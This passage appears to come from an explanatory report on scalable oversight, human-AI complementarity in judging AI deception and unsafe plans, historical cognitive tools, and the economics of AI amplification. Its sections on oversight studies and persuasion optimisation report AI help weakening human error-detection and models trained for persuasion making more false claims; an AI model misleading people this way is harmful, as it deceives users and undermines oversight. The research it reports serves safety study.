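On the questions where the model was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers improved their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. Most of that gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. The same researchers ran the subtask experiment mentioned earlier, which failed at detecting deception but produced gains on other tasks, including 25 points on reading comprehension and 10 on factual questions.

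*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* followed in October 2026, with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. The tasks included spotting deception, bias and dangerous plans by AI agents. Unaided groups of three people scored 62.5%, close to Claude Sonnet's 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would therefore have scored 78.0%.

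AI help reduced the number of errors that people could correct. Some raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, and others worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini. These are the groups' accuracies in per cent, split by whether the model that provided the help got the question right by itself:

| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, compared with Sonnet | 76 | 37 | 62.5 |
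| Three answers from Sonnet | 84 | 21 | 61.7 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 78 | 36 | 62.5 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89 | 22 | 64.5 |

People using the subtasks scored about one point more than Gemini alone, a difference that could easily be chance, and they did so by agreeing with Gemini more often. The researchers didn't assign the help at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But agreement also had a downside in the safety tasks. Unaided people correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while people who saw three answers correctly judged 81.2% and those who worked through subtasks 84.9%.

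The design of the help may explain part of this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters seldom chose the right one (11% of the time on one deception test). On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

Rules for choosing between human and AI answers didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tried 260 set-ups and picked the best-performing rule for each after seeing the results. On average, the combination still scored 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Knowing when to believe people is difficult, but they are still worth including because their errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors overlapped with each other.

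### When the pieces need judgement too

All these trials had an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues argue that for alignment research, dividing the work and debating it may not remove the hardest judgements. To assess whether the next AI model is safe, for example, someone might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to the new one. Experts may disagree about even this one piece of the assessment, and a mistake could invalidate everything that relies on the experiment. Current protocols assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly.

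The pieces of evidence may also share errors, which limits the value of combining them, just as it limits voting. Suppose ten studies find no sign that a model is dangerous, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong and every such study misses the danger, adding more studies of the same kind can't reduce the risk of missing it below 5%. Each study could be sound by its own standards, and a judge who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

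AI assistance can make such overlap worse. Training an AI on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, and reviewers who use the same assistant may start to think alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial in which four people rated a research paper based on the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Because the four new ratings came largely from a single source, their closer agreement does not justify greater certainty.

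Prover-estimator debate addresses part of the problem, because the estimator can estimate that several claims are likely to fail together. It still has to identify the connection between them, or at least treat it as possible, and people still have to judge the last claim. Relying on a few key studies would leave fewer connections to identify, but people would then have to trust whoever chose the studies.

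Bowkis and colleagues propose testing protocols on research that experts can judge but the participants can't, especially where the pieces of evidence are connected in complicated ways. They also suggest having one team use AI agents to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

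## What earlier tools for thinking amplified, and for whom

In several trials of AI help for judges, people with an assistant caught fewer of its errors than people without one. A cognitive tool is anything that makes some mental work easier or better. Older tools of this kind have a longer record, which includes evidence on which abilities a tool improves, who benefits, and what happens to people who come to rely on it.

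### Engelbart's programme

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed in 1962 that computers could help people understand and solve complex problems. He argued that anyone who functions well in a modern society already relies on four kinds of help:

- Artifacts are physical tools, such as pencils, cars and computers.
- Language includes the concepts people use to divide up the world and the symbols they attach to them.
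- Methodology covers the procedures and strategies people use to organise their work.
- Training is the practice they need to use the other three well.

Engelbart wanted to redesign artifacts, language, methodology and training together, with the person as part of the system. The amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system, as it does in Christiano's A⁺, and he was not trying to raise anyone's native intelligence.

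He also thought that people solve large problems in small steps, and that the four kinds of help make the steps small enough. Writing a memo, for example, involves planning, working out the content, composing the text, producing copies and sending them out. It also takes knowing which of these to do and when, which he called an executive capability. GPT-5.2 seems to have lacked something like this when it had to split up mathematics problems without hints.

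A small improvement to one part of the system can change the rest, because the parts depend on one another. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any line from an old draft. This would save typing and let a writer put down thoughts in any order, rearrange them quickly and keep track of a more complicated argument. A writer who used it only to type faster would miss most of the benefit.

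In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick to see how much writing tools matter. The test passage took 7 seconds to type and 20 seconds to write by hand. With the brick, writing was slower and less precise, and copying the passage twice tired the arm. Engelbart suggested that if every pencil had been this clumsy, people would have kept different records, done fewer calculations and perhaps given up on difficult ideas. The test shows only that a clumsy pencil slows people down. The effect on a culture is speculation, and he claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for it.

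He expected the market to deliver better equipment slowly, in small steps. Research could speed this up by demonstrating new ways of working, because competitive people would then want the equipment. He also described a cheap portable device that could find any dictionary entry within three seconds. He thought invention, commercial interest and public taste might easily have produced it a few generations earlier. On this view, which abilities tools amplify depends partly on what people will pay for.

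### The abacus and satellite navigation

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre, sorts tools by how people fare without them. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he calls the abacus a complementary tool, because expert users can put it aside and calculate on an imagined one. He calls mechanical calculators and GPS competitive tools. They also make people more capable, but someone who loses them is "no better than when we started".

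The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* puts the distinction more strongly, claiming that competitive tools leave people worse off without them. This is a different claim, because a driver who never learned to find her way has missed a chance to learn, while one who has forgotten how has lost a skill. Krakauer warns that competitive tools threaten to diminish people's own abilities, so he may have meant both.

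The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology ethics institute, found Krakauer's definitions imprecise. He distinguishes tools by whether users can recreate the tool's workings in their heads. A calculator hides its method behind buttons and a display, so using one doesn't teach the method.

There is good evidence that children can learn from using an abacus. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 204 children, aged 5 to 7 at the start, at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. About half had three hours of abacus lessons a week in addition to ordinary mathematics, first with a real abacus and later with an imagined one. The others spent those three hours on extra practice from the standard curriculum.

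After three years, the abacus group was ahead by 0.60 standard deviations on a test of arithmetic, which puts the average child in that group above roughly 73% of the comparison group. The differences on two standardised tests were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.13. By chance, the abacus group had started out ahead on two of the four mathematics tests, so the final gap probably overstates the effect. But when the analysis allowed for each child's starting score, the abacus group still improved faster on the arithmetic test and one of the standardised tests.

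The abacus relies on spatial working memory, the ability to hold and rearrange images in the mind, and children who started with better spatial working memory gained the most from the lessons. Those with weaker spatial memory did about as well as they would have with ordinary lessons. More than 100 hours of abacus lessons amplified one skill, but working memory and other general abilities showed no lasting improvement.

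The evidence that satellite navigation makes people worse at finding their way is weaker. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability*. People who used GPS more tended to know less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and to report a poorer sense of direction (−0.25). Both associations are modest, and the first accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how well people knew their surroundings. GPS use was not significantly associated with how well people actually found their way, and 69% of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

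Correlations also can't show whether GPS weakens people's sense of direction or people with a poor sense of direction use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tried to separate the two by testing 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes and retesting 13 of them about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in between showed a steeper decline in spatial memory, and feeling that they had a poor sense of direction was not why they used it more. These results suggest that GPS use weakens spatial memory, but the retested group was small and its members weren't randomly assigned to use GPS. Studies of single journeys support the narrower conclusion that people who follow GPS directions learn less about the route than people who use a map.

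An AI assistant for judges could be either kind of tool. If it teaches them where errors tend to be easy to miss, they may get better at spotting errors that it misses. If they learn only to read its verdict, they will be no more helpful than before when that verdict is wrong. Researchers could find out which happens by testing the judges without the assistant after a few months of use.

### A model of who gains

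Krakauer's distinction concerns a tool's effects after people stop using it, while economists usually ask who benefits during use. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a worker who keeps improving a piece of work, such as a designer refining a product. At each step, she finds another possible improvement with probability γ and otherwise stops. Each improvement is worth M, after subtracting the cost of her effort.

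Let V be the total value she can expect to add. With probability γ, she gains M and is then back where she started, with V still to come:

V = γ(M + V)

Solving for V gives

V = γM/(1 − γ)

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the average number of improvements a worker makes. A worker with γ = 0.5 makes one, and a worker with γ = 0.9 makes nine. If M = 1 for both, they add 1 and 9 in total. If a design program then doubles M for both, they add 2 and 18, so the gap grows from 8 to 16. The program helps them equally with each improvement, but the second worker makes nine times as many.

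Agrawal and colleagues use the term "opportunity judgement" for the ability to find improvements. Carrying them out is a separate skill, and a tool usually helps workers who are weaker at it more. Software that draws perfect curves greatly helps someone with an unsteady hand but does little for someone who could draw them anyway. A tool can therefore narrow one difference between workers while widening another.

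Take a worker who is good at both finding improvements (γ = 0.6) and making them, and a colleague who is worse at both (γ = 0.5). An early tool mostly helps the colleague with execution, and a later one does nearly all the execution for both:

| | Gain per improvement (stronger, weaker) | Total value (stronger, weaker) | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
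| Early tool | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.8, 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Later tool | 4.0, 4.0 | 6.0, 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Agrawal and colleagues show that when workers differ a lot in execution relative to judgement, the gap between them first narrows and then widens as the tool improves. It narrows because the early tool makes up for poor execution, and later widens because better judgement is worth more when every improvement is worth more. If workers differ mainly in judgement, the gap widens from the start.

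The ratio in the last column never rises again. The predicted fall and rise is in absolute differences, but economists often measure wage inequality by ratios, such as how many times more a high earner makes than a low earner. Agrawal and colleagues note that relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality grows.

The paper also derives a fall and then a rise in inequality among workers who differ only in execution, but this looks like an artefact of its formula. The formula gives a worker with skill s and a tool of quality θ a gain of bs + θ/s per improvement, where b reflects how much the improvements are worth to her. With b = 1 and θ = 1, a worker with s = 0.5 gains 2.5 and one with s = 1 gains only 2. More skill shouldn't make anyone less productive here. The less skilled worker gains more only because the formula gives her a negative amount of effort, which the paper elsewhere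 rules out. If effort can't go below zero, the inequality due to execution falls to zero and stays there, and any later rise has to come from differences in judgement.

Knowing what to do with a result is another kind of judgement. Suppose an AI system raises a doctor's diagnostic accuracy from 70% to 90%, and that the right treatment has a benefit of 10 and the wrong one a harm of 5. When the doctor knows a treatment for the disease she has diagnosed, the expected net benefit rises from 5.5 to 8.5. The system therefore adds an average of 2.4 per patient for a doctor who knows a treatment 80% of the time, four times the 0.6 it adds for one who knows a treatment 20% of the time.

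People also put in less effort when they have a tool. In the model they are still better off, because the effort they save is worth more to them than any results they lose, but their chance of success on each attempt can go up or down. When someone judges AI output, saving effort could leave other people worse off, because the judge has to do the careful checking while others may suffer most of the harm from an error she misses.

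The model mostly treats γ as fixed, which suits a drawing program better than it suits generative AI, because a language model can suggest the next improvement as well as carry it out. Its effect on the gap between workers depends heavily on whether it brings people up to the same level of judgement or adds a little to what each already has. If it raised everyone's γ to 0.9, the gap between the first two workers would disappear. If it added 0.05 to each, their totals at M = 1 would go from 1 and 9 to about 1.2 and 19, and the gap would more than double.

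### Computers and wages

Computers raised productivity in the firms that adopted them and across the economy, but they also contributed to inequality. According to research that Agrawal and colleagues review, computers took over routine tasks. David Autor and colleagues argue that wage inequality rose because the skills needed for non-routine mental work were scarcer than those needed for non-routine manual work. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz add that education didn't keep up with demand for non-routine skills.

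This fits the idea that computers amplified judgement. A spreadsheet does the arithmetic for everyone, so knowing which sums are worth doing becomes more valuable. Other studies found that computers mainly benefited firms with access to expertise. Employers paid for the machines to produce more, and the workers who gained most were those whose skills the machines couldn't replace.

The causal evidence here is indirect. Agrawal and colleagues infer from the rise in inequality that workers must have differed more in judgement than in execution, but hardly any research measures the two separately. Goldin and Katz's explanation also gives schools a large role. With more graduates, the same computers might have produced a smaller wage gap.

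Microsoft's Kinect, a games accessory that tracks people's movements, gave researchers a cheap way to do machine vision. Florenta Teodoridis found that specialists in machine vision then published less, while generalists who were better at spotting uses for it benefited more. The specialists had been valuable partly because their work was hard, and the Kinect made much of it easy.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that good tools can make full automation less attractive. An automated system needs its judgement fixed in advance, while a person can adapt to the case in front of her. Small losses of judgement compound. If a person finds each next improvement with probability 0.9 and a machine is 90% as good at this, the machine's probability is 0.81. On average, the person makes nine improvements before failing to find another, and the machine makes about 4.3. Each of the machine's improvements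 would therefore have to be worth more than twice as much to match the person's total.

Some history supports this. Cash machines led to more people working in retail banking, and AT&T took nearly 100 years to fully automate telephone switching. But the argument assumes that tools for people improve while automated judgement stays the same. Iterated amplification is an attempt to improve automated judgement too. If it succeeds, it could close the gap between 0.9 and 0.81 and remove the economic reason for keeping a person involved.

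### Field studies of AI at work

So far, most studies of AI at work have found that it narrows differences between people doing the same job. Among the studies that Agrawal and colleagues review, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI recommendations helped newer and less productive call centre workers most, and Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant helped less experienced developers most. Experiments with other office work and writing have had similar results, which is what the model predicts for a tool that mainly replaces skill in execution.

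The exceptions involve work that depends more on judgement. In Kenya, AI business advice didn't help the owners of the lowest-performing small businesses. Among companies doing research, predictions from data increased innovation in those that already knew their field well. Someone still has to decide which advice and predictions are worth acting on.

Toni Roldán-Monés's experiment at a university debating competition, which gave randomly chosen debaters access to ChatGPT, comes closest to separating the two abilities. ChatGPT helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer, and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric, refutation and the quality of their arguments. If clarity depends mostly on execution and refutation mostly on judgement, ChatGPT replaced execution and amplified judgement. Because access was random, the experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT caused these differences,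 but classifying clarity as execution and refutation as judgement is an interpretation.

These results measure output and don't show what will happen to wages. The model assumes that pay follows productivity. If a new employee with AI can do what used to take ten years of experience, the employer might pay new staff more, pay experienced staff less or hire fewer people. Comparing workers within one call centre can't reveal a growing gap between the call centre and the company that supplies its AI system. The evidence that Agrawal and colleagues reviewed still left economy-wide effects unclear.

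Whether a tool narrows a gap also depends on who uses it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied ChatGPT use among thousands of Danish workers. Less experienced workers took it up sooner, which should help to reduce inequality, but women used it much less than men, and lower-paid workers used it slightly less than others.

Several forecasts suggest that AI will change high-wage jobs the most. They break each job into a list of tasks and estimate which ones AI can do. Agrawal and colleagues point out that these lists seldom include judgement, so the forecasts cover the stage at which AI takes over execution but miss a later stage in which differences in judgement could matter more. They explain the current fall in inequality by saying that AI is still in the first, equalising stage. This explanation is hard to test, because if inequality keeps falling, that could mean only that the later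 stage has not started.

### Printing and competition between printers

Early printing is a useful case for studying incentives, because printers in hundreds of European cities used much the same technology but some faced more competition than others. Comparing the effects of different tools doesn't reveal much about incentives, because the technology varies too.

The economist Jeremiah Dittmar assembled records of more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities. In *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (2013), he used the number and subjects of the books each firm printed every year to study how knowledge spread and cities grew. Researchers can use these records to see what a city printed as well as whether it had a press.

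The printing press's effects seem to have depended on what was printed. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, focused on religious writing during the Protestant Reformation and books that taught business skills. Cities that printed more business education books grew more, and cities that printed more Protestant material changed their institutions more. Competition between printers predicted how much of this content a city produced. The press made all kinds of copying cheaper, but the benefits of a cheap accounting manual went to people who could read it and had a business to run.

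A simple comparison of cities can't establish that competition was the cause. A prosperous trading city might attract more printers, buy more business books and grow faster, all because of its trade. To deal with this, Dittmar (2015), in *New media, competition and growth*, used the premature deaths of printers who owned and managed their firms. Such a death badly damaged the firm's output and changed the competition other printers faced, usually for reasons unrelated to the city's prospects. Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths in the same way and still found links between competition, content and outcomes.

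This is stronger evidence than most research on computers and wages provides, but it assumes that the deaths affected a city only through its printing industry. An outbreak of plague that killed a printer would also have killed his customers and disrupted trade. The deaths are also better evidence of the effects of competition than of the effects of particular books. A new rival could have made books cheaper, increased the number of titles and changed their subjects at the same time, and any of these might have helped the city grow.

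Readers and patrons paid for early printing, so competing printers had reason to print whatever would sell. That rewarded useful manuals but would have rewarded popular falsehoods just as well. Growth in a city's population or trade doesn't show that its readers became better informed, or that the gains reached people who couldn't read.

Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) draws a parallel with the present, suggesting that competition for attention among blogs, 24-hour news channels and online commentators may be a major cause of political turmoil. In the same article, the historian Margaret O'Mara calls the technology "an accelerant". The evidence for this parallel is weaker than for the historical finding, because nobody has an equivalent of the printers' deaths for online media. The parallel also leaves out that AI developers can train a system directly on any result they can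 measure, whereas a printer learned from sales which books to print next.

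## Why incentives decide which abilities AI amplifies

In 2019, Ought and Christiano, one of its donors and board members, argued that training on measurable results makes AI much better at some kinds of work than others. They thought the neglected work included answering many of the most important questions people face.

### The argument from measurable feedback

At that time, Ought wrote, people knew how to apply AI only to tasks with clear metrics or fast feedback. It called tasks closed if you can easily check whether you have completed them. In an open-ended task, part of the work is deciding what it means to do well. A talk by Ought gave these pairs:

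| Closed task | Open-ended task |
| --- | --- |
| Win a game of Go | Design a great board game |
| Increase a company's revenue | Increase the value it creates for society |
| Convince Bob to buy a book | Find a book that will help Bob |

In Christiano's example, it is easier to get someone to run a conference that wins high approval ratings than one that helps participants work out how to get what they actually want. Participants can fill in a rating form on the last day, but they may need a year to find out whether the conference helped them. Even an honest organiser will put most of her effort into raising the ratings if her next contract depends on them.

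The argument has three premises:

1. AI improves fastest at tasks where developers can measure success quickly and clearly.
2. Designing technology and influencing people often provide such measurements. Long-run questions, such as which climate policies will work, seldom do.
3. As AI makes the world more complex, good answers to long-run questions become more important.

On this argument, making AI useful for judgement is a form of differential progress, which means speeding up helpful abilities relative to harmful or less useful ones. Christiano thought factored evaluation would probably have this effect even if it didn't matter for alignment. The argument also assumes that skill learned on measurable tasks doesn't carry over to other tasks. If it did, AI would get better at open-ended questions anyway.

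### Mathematics and laboratory science

Mathematics, where AI has solved many open problems, fits the first premise well. Progress in biology has been slower. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that formal rules can settle whether a proof is correct, while testing a prediction about a protein requires a laboratory and a living system.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time into more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. They also reported a shift towards safer questions. The researchers recruited the scientists through online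 panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the backlog figures are based on the scientists' impressions rather than counts of hypotheses.

These results support the first premise but complicate the second. A new medicine is a technology, but feedback on it is slow. AI therefore helps less with some very useful engineering, as it does with long-run questions, so "technology" is too broad a term for what it helps with most.

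A backlog is also partly a problem of judgement. A laboratory with 100 hypotheses but only enough money to test five has to choose which five, and an AI system that only produces more hypotheses makes that choice harder.

Good data, as well as feedback, may help explain which abilities AI amplifies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with strong existing data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science. Good data and quick feedback often go together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

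The tasks scientists use AI for differ somewhat from those they consider important. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis. The six-point gap between analysis's share of sessions and its share of working time is small, and scientists may prefer to come up with ideas themselves.

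### Training for persuasion

Developers can measure a change of opinion within minutes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a language model. The researchers compared those the model tried to persuade with a control group. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. An AI system with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

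The researchers tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. In one, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the other, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's mind, and the system sent the best of at least 12 candidates. They also compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed in their later training, and told one model to use made-up information. The table shows the effects in percentage points:

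| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The inaccuracy was probably a by-product. More persuasive systems made more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims was wrong, but false claims didn't seem to persuade people better than true ones. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, and the number of inaccurate claims had no clear association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of settings would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of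 them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

As with the proxy goals described earlier, training here improved what it measured and damaged something else. But accuracy was also measurable, since an AI system had rated nearly half a million claims. The system for choosing replies didn't take accuracy into account. A developer who cared about accuracy could include it and might lose little persuasive power.

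*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a similar attempted repair that combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean demonstrations and penalties for misaligned strategies. The combination balanced persuasiveness and alignment better than any of the three did alone. Even so, an accurate persuader can mention only the facts that favour its side, and it is much harder to score whether people come away with a sounder view of the issue.

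The experiments also suggest some limits on AI persuasion. Training a model with ten times as much computation added only about 1.6 points. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would voluntarily have such long and demanding political conversations.

### An AI that chooses experiments well

The best evidence against the 2019 argument concerns research taste, which covers choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two on eight open-ended AI research tasks, including selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test only proposed experiments and drew conclusions. The same separate coding agent carried out the experiments in every run, so the tested model's programming skill made little difference.

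At least two human experts (24 in all) attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt by dividing the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The ratio for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These models' final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

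Deciding which experiment to run next takes judgement, and Jaffe and Sherburn note that developers may not yet be training AI for that judgement directly. If so, the skill carried over from general progress, and the 2019 argument assumes that such carry-over doesn't happen.

However, the benchmark supplied both the problem and the measure of success, and scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their own scores.

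If hiding the score always halves a model's efficiency, and efficiency doubles every three months, the handicap amounts to about three months of progress, which would weaken the 2019 argument. But these experiments still had a fixed score, and the task description gave the models enough information to guess at it. The models built their own tests in almost every run. Someone choosing a climate policy has far less information to build a test from.

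None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did the experts' submissions. The strongest experts were better at recognising lucky results because they first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Models do worse when the only standard is what experts think. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. It estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and Opus 5, which had roughly matched the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks, did little better than guessing. There were only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about ten points.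 The answers also record researchers' preferences, so a model would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used a different standard. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This standard has its own bias, since it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody pursued.

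In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators said it was unclear how well progress on one such benchmark would carry over to others, and suspected that models would be much stronger by now if that were easy. The evidence so far suggests that skill carries over fairly well to problems with a hidden score, and less well to those that only human judgement can settle. The gap between these two kinds of problem seems narrower than the one Ought described in 2019.

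### Does amplification speed up everything?

Methods that improve an AI system's judgement may also make it more capable in general. A model that can plan research into climate policy can probably plan research into weapons, and Deep Cogito already uses iterated amplification to train general-purpose models. Better judgement can also serve bad ends directly, by helping cartels coordinate or propagandists predict what people will believe. A group with better forecasts could use them to gain money and influence, then use both to improve its forecasts further.

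Part of the reply is that differential progress concerns relative speed. Suppose AI would otherwise make measurable work ten times as productive and judgement twice as productive. A method that adds 50% to both multipliers raises them to 15 and 3, so the gap is still a factor of five. A method that raises them to 12 and 6 narrows the gap to a factor of two. But this second method still makes measurable work more powerful than it would have been, so it could do harm if the danger comes from how soon powerful technology arrives.

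There is some reason to expect amplification to favour judgement. Where developers can measure an outcome, they can train on it directly. They don't need a tree of helpers to see whether a program passes its tests, and Hackenburg and colleagues needed only records of conversations to make models more persuasive. Amplification should therefore add most where direct training works badly. This argument holds better for factored evaluation than for the loop of amplification and distillation, which works well when there is an answer key. Some manipulation is also open-ended, such as keeping a population loyal for decades, and would benefit from the same methods.

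Another reply is that developers can choose what to amplify and who gets access. TASTE concerns only safety research, and its creators share it with safety researchers on request. The same commenter called such work "more differential" than other efforts to automate alignment research. But a model that learns to judge safety proposals may also get better at judging proposals for making AI more powerful.

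The case for differential progress is weaker if skills carry over easily between tasks, because judgement will then improve without special effort, and a project aimed at judgement will speed up other abilities too. If skills hardly carry over, targeted projects are more necessary and less likely to help anyone do harm. The case is therefore strongest for ways of evaluating answers in particular fields with slow feedback, and weakest for general training methods.

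### What could change the incentives

Buyers can pay for accuracy only if they can recognise it. To judge an expert's work, people usually rely on another expert they trust, someone who can follow the reasoning, or the eventual results. A buyer who has none of these can pay only for an answer that looks good.

Which abilities AI amplifies depends a lot on who pays, as it did with early printing. Scientists have a strong reason to want accurate tools because they do much of the checking themselves. Codreanu told Hall that of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. A more reliable tool would reduce the time they spend checking. In politics, a campaign pays for the persuasion, but voters are harmed when it misinforms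 them.

Public funding could speed up slow feedback. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. More laboratories would help, but most laboratory work can't yet be automated. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist, told Hall that automation mostly covers some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

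Funders could also pay for ways to measure judgement. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and then kept only the preferences the researchers felt strongly about, which raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores helped raise it to 77%. Training on such data would give a model feedback on something developers previously couldn't measure. But the model would get no training on close calls, and it would learn the researchers' shared mistakes along with their good sense.

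A third possibility is to reward sound steps. Ought argued that when an outcome takes years to appear, people need to evaluate the process behind an answer and the arguments for and against it. It later called this idea "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". Ought's example was a person deciding between glasses and laser eye surgery. She can't tell which of two recommendations is right, but she can check whether a list of risks matches the results of a clinical trial. Training can reward that step without waiting ten years to see how her eyes are.

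The experts in TasteVal are another example. A system rewarded only for its best score has little reason to repeat a successful experiment, since the repeat may show that the first result was luck. A supervisor who rewards good method could give credit for the repeat regardless of its outcome.

Supervising steps also has drawbacks. Each step may look sound even though the argument leaves out something important, as happened with the film reviews in Ought's experiments. People may also reject a good method because they don't understand it. Where developers can measure outcomes, a system free to use any method that works will probably outperform one limited to methods that people approve of, and customers will tend to buy the better performer.

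Process supervision has a better chance in cases like the transit plan, where the real outcome comes too late to train on. But a developer could still train a rival system on whether city officials like the plan, which takes an afternoon to find out. For process supervision to succeed, the city would have to prefer the system whose steps it can check, even when the rival's plan looks better.
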